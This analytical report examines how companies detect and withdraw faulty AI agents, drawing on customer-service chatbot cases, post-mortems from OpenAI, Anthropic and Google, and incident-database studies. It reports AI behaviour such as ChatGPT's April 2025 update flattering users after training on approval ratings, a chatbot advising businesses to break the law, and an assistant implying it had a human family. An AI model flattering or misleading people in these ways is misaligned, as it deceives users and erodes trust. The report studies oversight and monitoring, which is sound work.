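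In October 2022, before Maxwell's complaint, Monika Ostroff, the head of another eating-disorder charity, reported that Tessa had told her to choose "healthy" snacks over a bag of chips. The wording soon disappeared. Rauws said that in early 2023 NEDA notified Cass about an unsuitable answer from the generative feature, and that Cass dealt with it "right away". Thompson did not know which incident he meant. She told Gizmodo that more than 2,500 people had used Tessa and that NEDA had seen nothing like the weight-loss advice before. If Rauws is right, NEDA knew of a problem with the new feature months before the backlash.

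NEDA had the text patched after private complaints, but paused the whole chatbot after Maxwell complained publicly. This suggests that publicity led to a stronger response, but also that NEDA could act on a complaint without it. The comparison is rough because the faults differed too. Ostroff had found one objectionable passage, which someone could delete. Maxwell had shown that Tessa could compose harmful advice, and the psychologist Alexis Conason got similar advice when she tried it. Deleting one answer would not have stopped Tessa from composing others, so NEDA might have paused it even if Maxwell had sent her screenshots privately.

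#### Virgin Money, January 2025

The British bank Virgin Money removed a chatbot that had scolded a customer for using the bank's name. David Birch, a commentator on financial technology, asked whether he could merge two Virgin Money ISAs (tax-free savings accounts). The chatbot answered, "Please don't use words like that." Birch posted a screenshot on LinkedIn. The following week, on 30 January, *Virgin Money chatbot tells off customer who typed word 'virgin'* (Hogg, 2025) reported that the chatbot was gone. The bank therefore removed it within about ten days of the post.

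Virgin Money apologized in a comment under Birch's post and said that it had "promptly removed the chatbot once we became aware of the issue". The post was very likely the trigger, because the bank had plainly read it and said it removed the chatbot after learning of the fault. The bank also gave up little by removing the chatbot, which was an older model already scheduled for improvement. A newer one, Redi, had been available since June 2024. Redi did not make the same mistake when given Birch's question, and could pass customers to a human.

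#### Woolworths' Olive, early 2026

Woolworths removed only the scripted lines about family that its AI assistant, Olive, had been using on phone calls with customers, and the date of the removal is uncertain. The Sizzle, an Australian technology newsletter, reported that several customers had described such calls over the previous month, one of them on Reddit. On 24 February 2026 an X user wrote that their mother had had a similar call, and by 27 February RNZ had covered the story in New Zealand in *Australian supermarket giant reins in AI assistant claiming to be human* (2026).

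In a statement carried in Mediaweek's *Woolworths reins in AI helper 'Olive' after unhinged 'mother' chats*, Woolworths said only that it had made the change "recently". If The Sizzle's account covers the first complaints, Woolworths acted within about a month of them. It may have acted before newspapers reported the complaints, in which case press coverage was not the trigger.

The lines were an employee's attempt to make Olive seem more personal. The company said feedback about Olive had been very positive and many customers had noted its personality, so it may not have considered the lines a fault until people objected. A content monitor that looked for departures from approved text would not have flagged them, because they were approved.

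Woolworths had good reason to keep Olive running. In January it had announced a partnership with Google that would let the assistant add items to customers' shopping baskets (University of Sydney, *Do Woolworths shoppers want Google AI adding items to buy?*, 2026). It promoted the upgrade to investors in the same week that the story about Olive's mother spread.

### MyCity: criticized in 2024, online until 2026

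New York City kept a chatbot online for 22 months after journalists showed it was telling businesses to break the law. The city launched the MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions about regulations. On 29 March 2024, The Markup and THE CITY reported that the chatbot had said employers could take a share of workers' tips and shops could refuse cash. It had also said landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers, which is illegal except in rare circumstances.

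Four days later Mayor Eric Adams said that the chatbot would stay, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). By then the city had changed its web page to call the chatbot "a beta product" and to tell visitors not to treat its answers as legal or professional advice. But when The Markup asked whether it could use the chatbot for professional business advice, the chatbot answered yes. The city later improved some answers and appeared to restrict the questions the chatbot would take.

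The city already had detailed examples of the chatbot's fault in April 2024, so better monitoring would not have changed its decision to leave the chatbot up. Adams said he had given the whole story to the team and told them to fix the problems. Ingrid Lewis-Martin, his chief advisor, compared the chatbot to MapQuest, an online map service that made mistakes in its early days and then improved. Julia Stoyanovich, a professor at New York University, called the decision "reckless and irresponsible", according to NYU Tandon's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*.

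New York City took down its chatbot only under a new mayor. In January 2026 Zohran Mamdani, facing a $12 billion budget gap, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars. By 4 February the city had posted on the chatbot's page that the "beta test has ended". The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) quotes the mayor's spokesperson, who confirmed that a member of his transition team had seen the newsrooms' reporting and suggested the chatbot as a possible saving.

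The 2024 reporting was therefore probably one trigger for the shutdown, but it was not enough alone. The city also needed a mayor who had not promoted the chatbot and who was looking for cuts. The savings were mostly symbolic, as half a million dollars is about 0.004% of the budget gap, and Mamdani acknowledged that it could not close the gap. The chatbot was also a small part of the wider MyCity system. The city had spent $100 million on MyCity, which the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* described as poorly managed.

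### McDonald's and Taco Bell: years of viral mistakes

Customers have posted videos of AI drive-through ordering systems making mistakes since at least early 2023. McDonald's stopped using its first system but didn't give up on AI ordering, and Taco Bell kept its system.

McDonald's and IBM began testing automated ordering in 2021. In February 2023 Fortune (2023) reported that customers had received nine sweet teas, or unwanted butter and ketchup, and that some were posting about such mistakes on TikTok. The test continued. In June 2024 McDonald's announced that it would end the test by 26 July, according to an internal email that The Independent described. The system was then in more than 100 restaurants (Morris, 2024, *McDonald's just fired its drive-thru AI and is turning to humans instead*).

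Ridicule can build up over 16 months, so the delay does not rule out publicity as a cause. Poor performance explains the decision at least as well. NACS's *McDonald's Ends AI Experiment at Drive-Thrus* cites reports that accuracy was in the low-to-mid 80% range. If accuracy means the share of correct orders, roughly one order in six was wrong, and restaurant staff would have seen the mistakes every day regardless of what was posted on TikTok. Insiders blamed the system's trouble with accents, and The Independent also mentions cost. Comparison with rivals may have made the system look worse. The British arm of the chicken chain Popeyes had just launched an AI drive-through after reporting 97% accuracy in a pilot, according to ABC News' *McDonald's is ending its test run of AI-powered drive-thrus with IBM*.

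McDonald's said only that it was ending the partnership after "thoughtful review" and that voice ordering would be part of its future. It kept to that plan, and by June 2026 ArchIQ, a new system built with Google, had handled a million transactions at five test sites, according to PYMNTS's *McDonald's Fired Its AI. Now It's Back With Google's* (2026). The company plans to deploy it across its network, starting in the United States in 2027.

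ArchIQ also weighs bags before they leave the window (PYMNTS, *McDonald's Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru*, 2026). If the system compares the weight with the recorded order, it could catch a missing burger without anyone complaining, but not an order the AI had misheard, because the bag would match the wrong order.

Taco Bell expanded its AI ordering system while people were mocking it. The system took orders at more than 100 restaurants in late 2024 and more than 500 by mid-2025, according to United Nations University. That summer a customer's order for 18,000 cups of water became the best-known prank on it. Accounts conflict on whether the prank worked. Restaurant Technology News' *How Taco Bell's AI Drive-Thru Became a Viral Sensation* (2025) describes the system as "dutifully processing" the order, whereas BroBible's *Taco Bell Reconsidering A.I. In Drive-Thrus After Backlash And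 Viral Pranks* describes the attempt as unsuccessful, with an employee taking over.

Dane Mathews, Taco Bell's chief digital and technology officer, admitted to the Wall Street Journal that the company's drive-thru voice AI sometimes disappointed him. Taco Bell advised restaurants to monitor it closely and pair it with staff at busy times. The company still expanded its use of the AI, despite headlines that suggested a retreat. Revell (2026) reported in *Taco Bell ramps up voice AI use across nearly 900 drive-thrus* that it was in more than 890 restaurants across 38 states by July 2026. A year earlier, it was in 500, so the number had grown by nearly 80%.

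Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Yum! Brands executive pushes back against AI hate* that an executive of Yum! Brands, Taco Bell's owner, defended the system in October, saying it made workers' jobs easier and helped to keep them. The backlash may have influenced the advice on staffing, but Taco Bell also had plenty of its own evidence, from two million orders, of where the AI struggled.

### Air Canada: a legal claim instead of a viral post

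A customer's legal claim exposed false advice from Air Canada's chatbot. In 2022 Jake Moffatt consulted the chatbot after his grandmother died. It told him that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). Air Canada had no such policy and refused him the discount. Before the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline liable in February 2024.

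Moffatt's request for the discount gave Air Canada reason to suspect that its chatbot might be giving customers wrong information, well before the case attracted wide attention. The airline denied responsibility. Other customers could have received similar advice and given up when the airline refused to pay, since few people would go to a tribunal over part of an air fare.

The publicity came mostly after the ruling. In March 2024 Kevin Kim, New York's commissioner for small business services, mentioned the case while praising the MyCity chatbot and said, "That can't happen to government." The Markup and THE CITY published their investigation of MyCity later that month. Lawyers were still discussing the ruling in October 2026, when *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, 2026) discussed it in relation to South African companies. Most of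 this discussion is about who must pay, with little about when Air Canada corrected the chatbot. The case is therefore better evidence of how a believable error can surface than of what makes a company switch an agent off.

### What seems to separate the outcomes

Four features might explain why some operators acted quickly and others did not: how easily someone could show the fault in a single image, how little the operator would lose by switching the agent off, whether human staff could take over its work, and whether the operator was public or private. Treated as yes-or-no, these features make 16 possible combinations, and seven cases cannot cover even half of them. Any pattern in these cases could therefore disappear when a few more are added.

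| Agent | What the operator did, and when | Fault in one image? | Cost of switching off | Human service behind it | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tessa** | Paused it within 24 hours of receiving screenshots | Yes, for people who know about eating disorders | High for users, with the helpline closing | Helpline closing | Charity |
| **Virgin Money** | Removed it within about ten days of the post | Yes | Low; a newer chatbot was available | Yes, through the newer chatbot | Private |
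| **Olive** | Removed the lines, probably within a month of the first reports | No; it happened on the telephone | Low for the lines, higher for the whole assistant | Probably; Olive took many calls, not all | Private |
| **MyCity** | Added warnings within four days; removed it after 22 months | Yes, for people who know the law | Low for users, high for the mayor who promoted it | Not documented | Public |
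| **McDonald's** | Announced the end of the test 16 months after press reports of errors | Yes, or in a short video | High; more than 100 restaurants | Yes | Private |
| **Taco Bell** | Advised closer supervision; kept expanding | Yes, or in a short video | High; more than 500 restaurants | Yes | Private |
| **Air Canada** | Contested the claim; date of any correction unclear | Only beside the real policy | Unknown | Yes, for refund claims | Private |

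How easily a fault could be shown to others explains less than the Chevrolet and DPD cases suggest. Drive-through mistakes were well suited to short videos, yet McDonald's kept using AI ordering for more than a year and Taco Bell never stopped. People heard Olive's remarks over the telephone and had to describe them in words, but Woolworths still removed them. Maxwell said Tessa's advice "might sound benign to the general listener", yet it led to the fastest withdrawal of the seven, probably because staff at an eating-disorder charity already understood why it was harmful.

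The difficulty and expense of making the change fit the outcomes better. Virgin Money had a replacement ready, and Woolworths only had to delete some text. Two withdrawals from summer 2026 also fit, although they involved product features rather than customer service. Stan (2026) reported in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* that Google Earth's AI feature lasted a day and an Instagram photo tool lasted a week. Few people can have come to depend on a feature within a week. The drive-through chains, by contrast, had spent years installing their systems and would have needed workers to take orders again.

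NEDA is an exception to this pattern. It withdrew Tessa two days before its helpline was due to close, although nearly 70,000 people had used the helpline the year before, according to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*. Leaving Tessa online would have meant giving diet tips to people with eating disorders, and the charity evidently judged that worse than offering them less help.

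MyCity is the opposite kind of exception. Users would have lost little if it had been removed, because the same information was on the city's website, where visitors now have to go. But Adams had presented it as an example of what AI could do for New Yorkers, so he would have had to admit a mistake to withdraw it, while Mamdani could blame his predecessor. The consequences for the person making the decision may therefore matter more than the consequences for the organization.

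MyCity was the only one of the seven agents run by a government, and it stayed up longer after detailed public criticism than any agent whose operator eventually withdrew it. A city does not lose customers to a competitor when its chatbot gives bad advice, which might make it slower to act. But Taco Bell has competitors and kept its system anyway, so a single government case is weak evidence. Elections may also put pressure on a city to act, as competition does on a company, but later.

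Human staff can make an AI agent both easier to switch off and easier to keep. DPD could disable its AI because people were still answering the telephone. At a Taco Bell, an employee can take over from the AI during an order, so a mistake often delays the order by only a few seconds and the chain has less reason to withdraw the system.

Those interventions also give a company information that does not depend on customer complaints. The burger chain Checkers & Rally's uses AI to take 1.1 million drive-through orders a month, and the orders that need a crew member to step in have fallen by half since January 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally's AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026). A sudden rise in that number could reveal a fault within hours, but a fall could mean either that the AI makes fewer mistakes or that busy workers have stopped listening for them.

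## Companies' own accounts of faults that users found first

DPD and Cursor have said almost nothing publicly about how they monitored their agents. DPD blamed an update without saying how it learned of the error, and Cursor did not say whether anyone checked its support bot's emails. AI developers have sometimes disclosed more. After complaints about their products, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each published a post-mortem that discussed the checks they had run and what had gone wrong.

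The products were a general assistant, coding tools and a search feature, and the companies behind them measure far more than a retailer does. They employ engineers to build tests, and they can try a change on a small share of their very large user base before releasing it to everyone. If a fault gets past these checks, a similar one would probably get past a parcel firm too. But a parcel firm's chatbot has a narrower job, so its staff can more easily define a wrong answer. They could also read a larger share of its conversations.

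Companies have little reason to publish post-mortems about faults that their tests caught before release, so readers can learn from these accounts how internal detection fails, but not how often.

Internal signals failed in three ways in these episodes. Sometimes none of the company's tests measured what was going wrong. Sometimes the company had a signal but gave more weight to something else. And sometimes it had received real reports of the fault but could not tell them apart from ordinary complaints.

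### OpenAI's flattering update, April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that the new reward and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

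OpenAI put the new model through four kinds of check before launch:

- Offline tests used fixed sets of questions to measure math, coding, chat performance and personality.
- Safety tests looked mostly for help given to malicious users, and also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide. A bad result could block a launch.
- In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new model while OpenAI compared their thumbs ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers and how much they used it.
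- Experienced staff talked to the model at length to see how it felt in use, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check".

The offline and safety tests looked good because none of them measured flattery. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, but their work was not part of the release process.

The A/B test had a different weakness. It relied partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of feedback that OpenAI had just added to the training. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would probably get good ratings, so the flattery itself may have produced the good result.

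Some of the staff who talked to the model sensed that something was off, but OpenAI wrote that they had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, the usual term for a model's tendency to flatter and agree. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe a clearer warning in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the new version was too eager to prolong conversations and validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, the testers had named the problem before launch, and OpenAI's post-mortem made their warning sound vaguer than it was.

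OpenAI launched anyway, based on the A/B test. Four employees told the Times that people who tried this version were also more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily, and that rate had become an important measure for the product team. The testers could offer only their judgment, without a score to compare with those results.

OpenAI began releasing the ChatGPT update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained right away. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the system prompt that night and started the rollback on Monday, so users had the faulty version for roughly three to five days.

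Public complaints were probably the trigger. OpenAI was also watching usage and users' feedback inside ChatGPT, but the update had done well on its measurements before launch, and neither OpenAI nor the Times reporters mention any usage figure that counted against it after launch.

The company had also received a warning in March, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders got emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into the messages. At the time, OpenAI was searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of psychological distress, so it could not count how many other users were in the same state.

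The rollback removed only part of the problem. OpenAI restored a version from late March, which was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman publicly said had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI didn't go back further because that would have lost gains in math, science and coding.

In its post-mortem, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let behavior problems block a launch even when the numbers looked good, and to offer some updates first to volunteers who would give direct feedback. A smaller episode suggests that the company still found it hard to decide when an odd signal mattered, even after measuring it. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and staff checked for verbal tics. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%. The rise did not look alarming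 to staff, and a company can't investigate every harmless tic. A few months later, with GPT-5.4, both staff and users noticed an even bigger increase.

### Three changes to Claude Code, March and April 2026

Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for writing software. A developer gives it a task, and the Claude model reads files, edits them and runs programs. In March and April 2026 many users complained that it was getting worse. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, Anthropic blamed three separate changes to the software around the model, not to the model itself. That software controls how much reasoning the model does, how much of its earlier work it can access and what standing instructions it receives. A retailer that builds a chatbot on someone else's model works on much the same layer, so this case may be closer to DPD's or Cursor's than it first appears.

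Anthropic made the earliest change deliberately on 4 March, lowering Claude Code's default amount of reasoning from high to medium because Claude sometimes thought for so long at the high setting that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the medium setting had given slightly worse results but much shorter waits, and the company explained the change in a message in the program. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people left it at medium, and on 7 April the company went back to the higher default.

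Anthropic already knew about this fault because it had made the change on purpose and expected some loss of quality, but it misjudged how much users would mind. In early April Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, who posts on Hacker News as bcherny, still called the medium setting a "sweet spot" for most users. Complaints therefore took 34 days to overturn the decision. The delay may have been longer for some customers, because Claude Code's list of changes for 7 April mentions business customers and people who use Claude through Anthropic's programming interface or a cloud provider, but not individual subscribers, according to VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude*.

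On 26 March Anthropic released a change to Claude Code that contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model has a record of why it made each edit. The change was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away, but it deleted reasoning again at every later turn of that session. As the record shrank, users saw Claude forget things, repeat itself and make odd choices. The deletions also meant that the system had to reprocess text it would otherwise have stored, which Anthropic believes is why some people used up their allowance unusually fast. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

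The faulty code had passed several human and automated reviews, automated tests and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which short tests are unlikely to include. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran only on the company's internal systems. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning and suppressed the bug in most sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested versions meant for the public. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

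Anthropic called long-idle sessions a "corner case", but they were routine for some users. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a comment on the post-mortem, the software developer Willison (2026) reported having 11 such sessions open on his computer and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new ones. One heavy user may not be typical, but his habits suggest that Anthropic had based its tests on an idea of normal use that differed from what some of its best customers were doing.

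Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. Opus 4.7 came out on 16 April, so this result doesn't show that a review with the models available in March would have caught the bug.

Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so on the day of its release Anthropic added an instruction limiting Claude to 25 words between steps and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final answer. Several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. Users' complaints prompted an investigation, in which staff ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the instructions to see what each one did. One test showed a 3% drop in quality, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April, four days after adding it.

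### Real complaints among ordinary ones

Anthropic began looking into the complaints in early March, but at first it could not distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. People regularly complain about AI models, and Willison (2025) observed that reports of declining quality often turn out to be unfounded. The three changes also affected different people at different times, so the reports looked vague and inconsistent. In late March, for example, someone who returned to a session from the day before would have found Claude forgetful, while a colleague who had just started a new one might have noticed nothing.

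Some of the most widely shared evidence was also wrong. On 12 April BridgeMind, which runs a test of how often models make things up, announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% accuracy to 68.3%. According to VentureBeat, Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, pointed out that the earlier score came from six tasks and the later one from 30. On the six tasks in both runs, the score fell only from 87.6% to 85.4%, which could easily be chance.

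Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group of the chipmaker AMD, made a more careful complaint. On 2 April she published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions, which she said showed Claude reasoning less and starting to edit code before it had read enough. Cherny objected that a recent change had hidden Claude's reasoning from the stored transcripts, so an analyst might think it had disappeared. This was a fair criticism of one of her measures, but her overall conclusion held up well. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* judged that the symptoms she described closely matched the causes Anthropic later admitted.

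The volume of complaints was a poor guide to when the faults occurred. According to Anthropic's dates, none of the three faults was active between 10 and 16 April, yet Laurenzo's analysis spread widely on X on 11 April and BridgeMind posted its claim the next day. Some users may still have been running an older version, and many were describing problems from March.

Anthropic had run into the same difficulty in August 2025, when three bugs in the systems that run Claude overlapped. The company's account, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), describes one that began on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of one model's requests to the wrong servers. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers made the misrouting much more common, and two days later it affected 16% of that model's requests in the worst hour. Negative reports from users also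 jumped on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect them with the change. They corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the bug began and six days after the jump in reports.

Anthropic's tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited when engineers could read conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so they could not easily look for examples. On its *Model output quality* (2025) incident page, Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that helped it find and isolate the bugs.

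Another of the August bugs sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and it affected one model for eight days. It would have been easy to detect, because checking for unexpected characters doesn't require knowing the right answer to a question. Anthropic added such a check only after the incident.

Investigating complaints does not always reveal a large fault. In the autumn of 2025, users said that Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, was getting worse, although OpenAI's staff had seen no immediate evidence of this in their own use or in the main product figures. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo and the Codex team, 2025) reported that a full-time investigation had found several small problems but no single large one. The small problems included some older hardware that performed slightly worse and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of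 sessions.

The Codex team made its progress by improving the reports it received. It changed the feedback command so that engineers could trace a complaint to the exact machine that had produced the answer, and was soon sorting through more than 100 issues a day. It also moved all of OpenAI's staff to the version of Codex that customers used. Six months later, Anthropic promised that more of its employees would use the public version of Claude Code.

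### Faked screenshots

In May 2024, Google launched AI Overviews, which places an AI-written summary above search results, for everyone in the United States. Within about a week, people were sharing screenshots in which the summaries advised them to put glue on pizza or eat rocks. Google also had to deal with fake screenshots. Its head of search, Liz Reid, replied on 30 May.

Google admitted that some of the odd answers attributed to AI Overviews were real. It also said that people had shared "a very large number of faked screenshots", and that summaries giving dangerous advice on depression, smoking while pregnant and leaving dogs in cars had never appeared. Journalists partly confirmed both claims. Lifehacker found that some images had clearly been edited, but its staff obtained the glue advice themselves. Other outlets could not easily tell real answers from fakes. In the same article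 that reported Google's denial, Quartz listed a summary telling a depressed user to jump off the Golden Gate Bridge among the viral cases.

Google suggested that anyone who doubted a screenshot should run the search. That was reasonable advice on the first day, but it became much less useful once the company began removing bad answers. If the search no longer produces the answer in the screenshot, the screenshot may be fake or Google may have fixed the fault. Only Google's records can show which, and the company did not publish them or say how many fakes it had counted.

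A screenshot is weaker evidence for a company than it seems to the people sharing it. Staff have to confirm that it is real before they can look for a cause, and a company that reacts to every image could switch off a working system because of a joke. A firm with good logs can check in minutes, but a car dealership whose supplier holds the logs has to ask the supplier, and may find it simpler to switch the chatbot off. Reports sent from inside a product avoid this problem because they are attached to a real conversation. When users on Hacker News insisted that Claude Code was still failing, Cherny asked for the IDs of their feedback reports and could then read the sessions.

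Google's tests of AI Overviews before launch included samples of typical searches, but the errors came from unusual ones. The company wrote that practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, and that it had also seen nonsensical searches that seemed designed to produce errors. One of the few web pages on eating rocks was satire, which AI Overviews repeated as fact. Google kept AI Overviews running and made more than a dozen changes, such as showing fewer summaries for nonsensical questions and relying less on humor sites and forum posts.

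### Missing, outweighed or lost in noise

The table gives the time between each fault's release and its repair, which is an upper limit on how long the fault took to detect. It leaves out AI Overviews because Google did not date the individual faults.

| Fault | Released and repaired | Days | What happened to the internal signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT's flattery** | 24 April to about 29 April 2025 | 5 | Missing from the automated tests; testers' doubts outweighed |
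| **Claude requests sent to the wrong servers** | 5 August to 4 September 2025 | 30 | Missing from the tests; user reports lost in noise |
| **Stray characters in Claude's answers** | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | 8 | Missing; no check for them |
| **Less reasoning in Claude Code** | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | 34 | Outweighed by shorter waits |
| **Deleted reasoning in Claude Code** | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | 15 | Missing from the tests; user reports lost in noise |
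| **Word limits in Claude Code** | 16 to 20 April 2026 | 4 | Missing until staff ran broader tests |

The longest delay was for a change that Anthropic had made knowingly, and the shortest was for one that a better test exposed. Six faults at two companies are not enough for a general rule, but the pattern is plausible. Nobody has much reason to defend a recent change once a test shows that it did damage and brought little benefit. A deliberate trade-off has some advantages and supporters inside the company, so critics have to show that it was a mistake.

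When a signal is missing, a company needs to add a new measurement. This can be easy, as with the stray characters, but it is hard to think of the measurement beforehand. Fullpath's traffic alert, for example, worked as designed but did not show what the chatbot was saying.

More measurement does little to help when a company has already received a warning and decided that other considerations mattered more. OpenAI tried to address this failure by promising to let qualitative concerns block a launch, which gave testers' judgments a formal place in the decision. A small retailer may have no such testers, and the person who chose the chatbot may also decide whether a complaint about it is serious.

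When real reports are hard to pick out from the noise, the company needs to know which version each customer was using, when, and what they had asked. Anthropic and OpenAI could attach these details to each report automatically. An ordinary company could work out some of this by keeping a dated list of every change to its agent and comparing it with the dates of complaints. Anthropic's staff missed that comparison on 29 August. In its statement, DPD linked its error to an update from the day before, so its staff may have made such a comparison.

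### How far to trust a company's account of itself

The most believable parts of these post-mortems are the admissions that make the company look worse. OpenAI gained nothing by revealing that it had overruled its own testers. Anthropic wrote that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples "ultimately allowed us to identify and fix these problems", an awkward admission about its own testing from a company that sells AI to software engineers. The posts also contain dates, version numbers and the wording of an instruction, some of which users can check. According to InfoQ, a Reddit user reported that the instruction to be brief was still in Claude Code after Anthropic said it had removed it, although that may have been a different instruction with a similar purpose.

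A company's omissions are harder to see, and OpenAI's emerged over several accounts, each less flattering than the last. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which OpenAI published within days of the rollback, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback, but did not mention the testers or the A/B test. OpenAI's longer post of 2 May mentioned both. Neither post mentioned the flaws of the restored version, which Altman acknowledged separately on X, or the Slack discussion of sycophancy, which the Times reported in November after interviewing employees.

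Anthropic's post-mortem of April 2026 also leaves one suspected cause unexplained. After reading five sessions that a user had submitted, Cherny wrote, again as bcherny, that the user had already chosen high effort, so the lower default was not the cause. Claude had done no reasoning in the turns where it invented facts. Cherny suspected a feature that lets the model decide how much to think, and said his team was investigating. The post-mortem does not mention this feature, and customers did not learn what the team found. The team may have ruled the feature out, or it may have considered the behavior a limitation of the model rather than a fault in the product.

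Companies' statements about their motives deserve more caution than their statements about what happened. Anthropic said it had reduced reasoning, and deleted old reasoning, mainly to make the product faster. Both changes would also have saved computing power, which was scarce, and some users suspected this was the real reason. Anthropic acknowledged to Fortune that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but denied that it lowers quality to cope. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, found that the post-mortem did little to end the speculation. Outsiders cannot determine Anthropic's motive, and each change could have had more than one purpose.

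The size of a problem is just as hard to establish from outside. Anthropic reported a 3% drop on one test for one of the three changes. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% fall in the quality of Claude's code. These figures describe different things, and neither comes with enough detail for others to repeat the measurement. Google found a breach of its content policies in fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an AI Overview, but those policies cover harmful or obscene material. A summary can be wrong without breaking them, so the figure does not measure how often AI Overviews misled people.

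Companies' earlier statements are another reason for caution. Before the post-mortem, Anthropic's staff told users that the recent changes were intentional and disclosed, and Cherny answered a claim that the company had secretly weakened Claude Code with "This is false." That was probably accurate as far as he knew, since nobody has shown that Anthropic degraded the tool on purpose. But the company had been investigating reports for about a month by then, and customers affected by a real bug took such replies to mean that they were imagining it. Several told Nolan or wrote online that they felt "gaslit". In the first week of April, Anthropic did not yet know whether Claude Code had a fault, and an honest reply to customers would have said so.

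## Counts of recorded incidents: who discovers AI failures

Post-mortems cover too few cases to show how often companies miss faults. Public records of AI failures are the easiest source of more cases. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) found that outsiders had discovered 95% of 480 recorded incidents. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) found that 19 of 36 incidents, or 53%, had set off no alert. Both studies used failures that had become public, so neither figure is the share of all AI faults that companies miss.

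### Who found 480 recorded incidents

Mumtaz and colleagues wanted to know whether organizations monitor AI systems after release, report serious failures and withdraw faulty systems, as EU law and US guidelines ask. They started from 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database and limited the study to 2020–2026. They then narrowed the sample in three stages:

- A text search and a manual review left 1,123 records that concerned the oversight of AI systems in use.
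- Excluding malicious misuse and pure misinformation left 568.
- Two more manual reviews removed scams, impersonation, copyright disputes and other poor matches, which left 480.

These 480 incidents involve many kinds of AI, so the results don't give rates for customer-facing agents. The second stage may also have removed some faults that users provoked, since a prank like the $1 Tahoe could count as misuse.

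A program then ran a keyword search on the news reports and other data attached to each record. For example, words about recalls, suspensions or shutdowns counted as evidence that someone had withdrawn the system. For each legal or voluntary requirement, the program classified an incident as compliant, partly compliant, non-compliant or lacking enough evidence.

Internal monitoring had detected 24 of the incidents, or 5%. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or legal proceedings had brought the other 456 to light.

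These two groups add up to 480, so there is no category for incidents whose discoverer is unknown. DPD's incident would belong in that category, because the company did not disclose how it learned that its chatbot was swearing. According to the AI-generated summary in the OECD's entry, however, Ashley Beauchamp's tests prompted DPD to remove the AI feature. Anyone who classified the incident from that summary would record a customer as the discoverer. The AI Incident Database is separate from the OECD's, but it also relies on news reports, which often begin with the person who complained. Staff may therefore have been the first to notice some of the 456 incidents.

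#### The apparent benefit of internal monitoring

Mumtaz and colleagues' most important result, by their own account, is that 87.5% of the incidents that internal monitoring detected fully or partly met the EU's requirement to monitor high-risk AI systems after release, compared with 5.3% of the others. They suggest that monitoring may be the most effective single measure available to companies.

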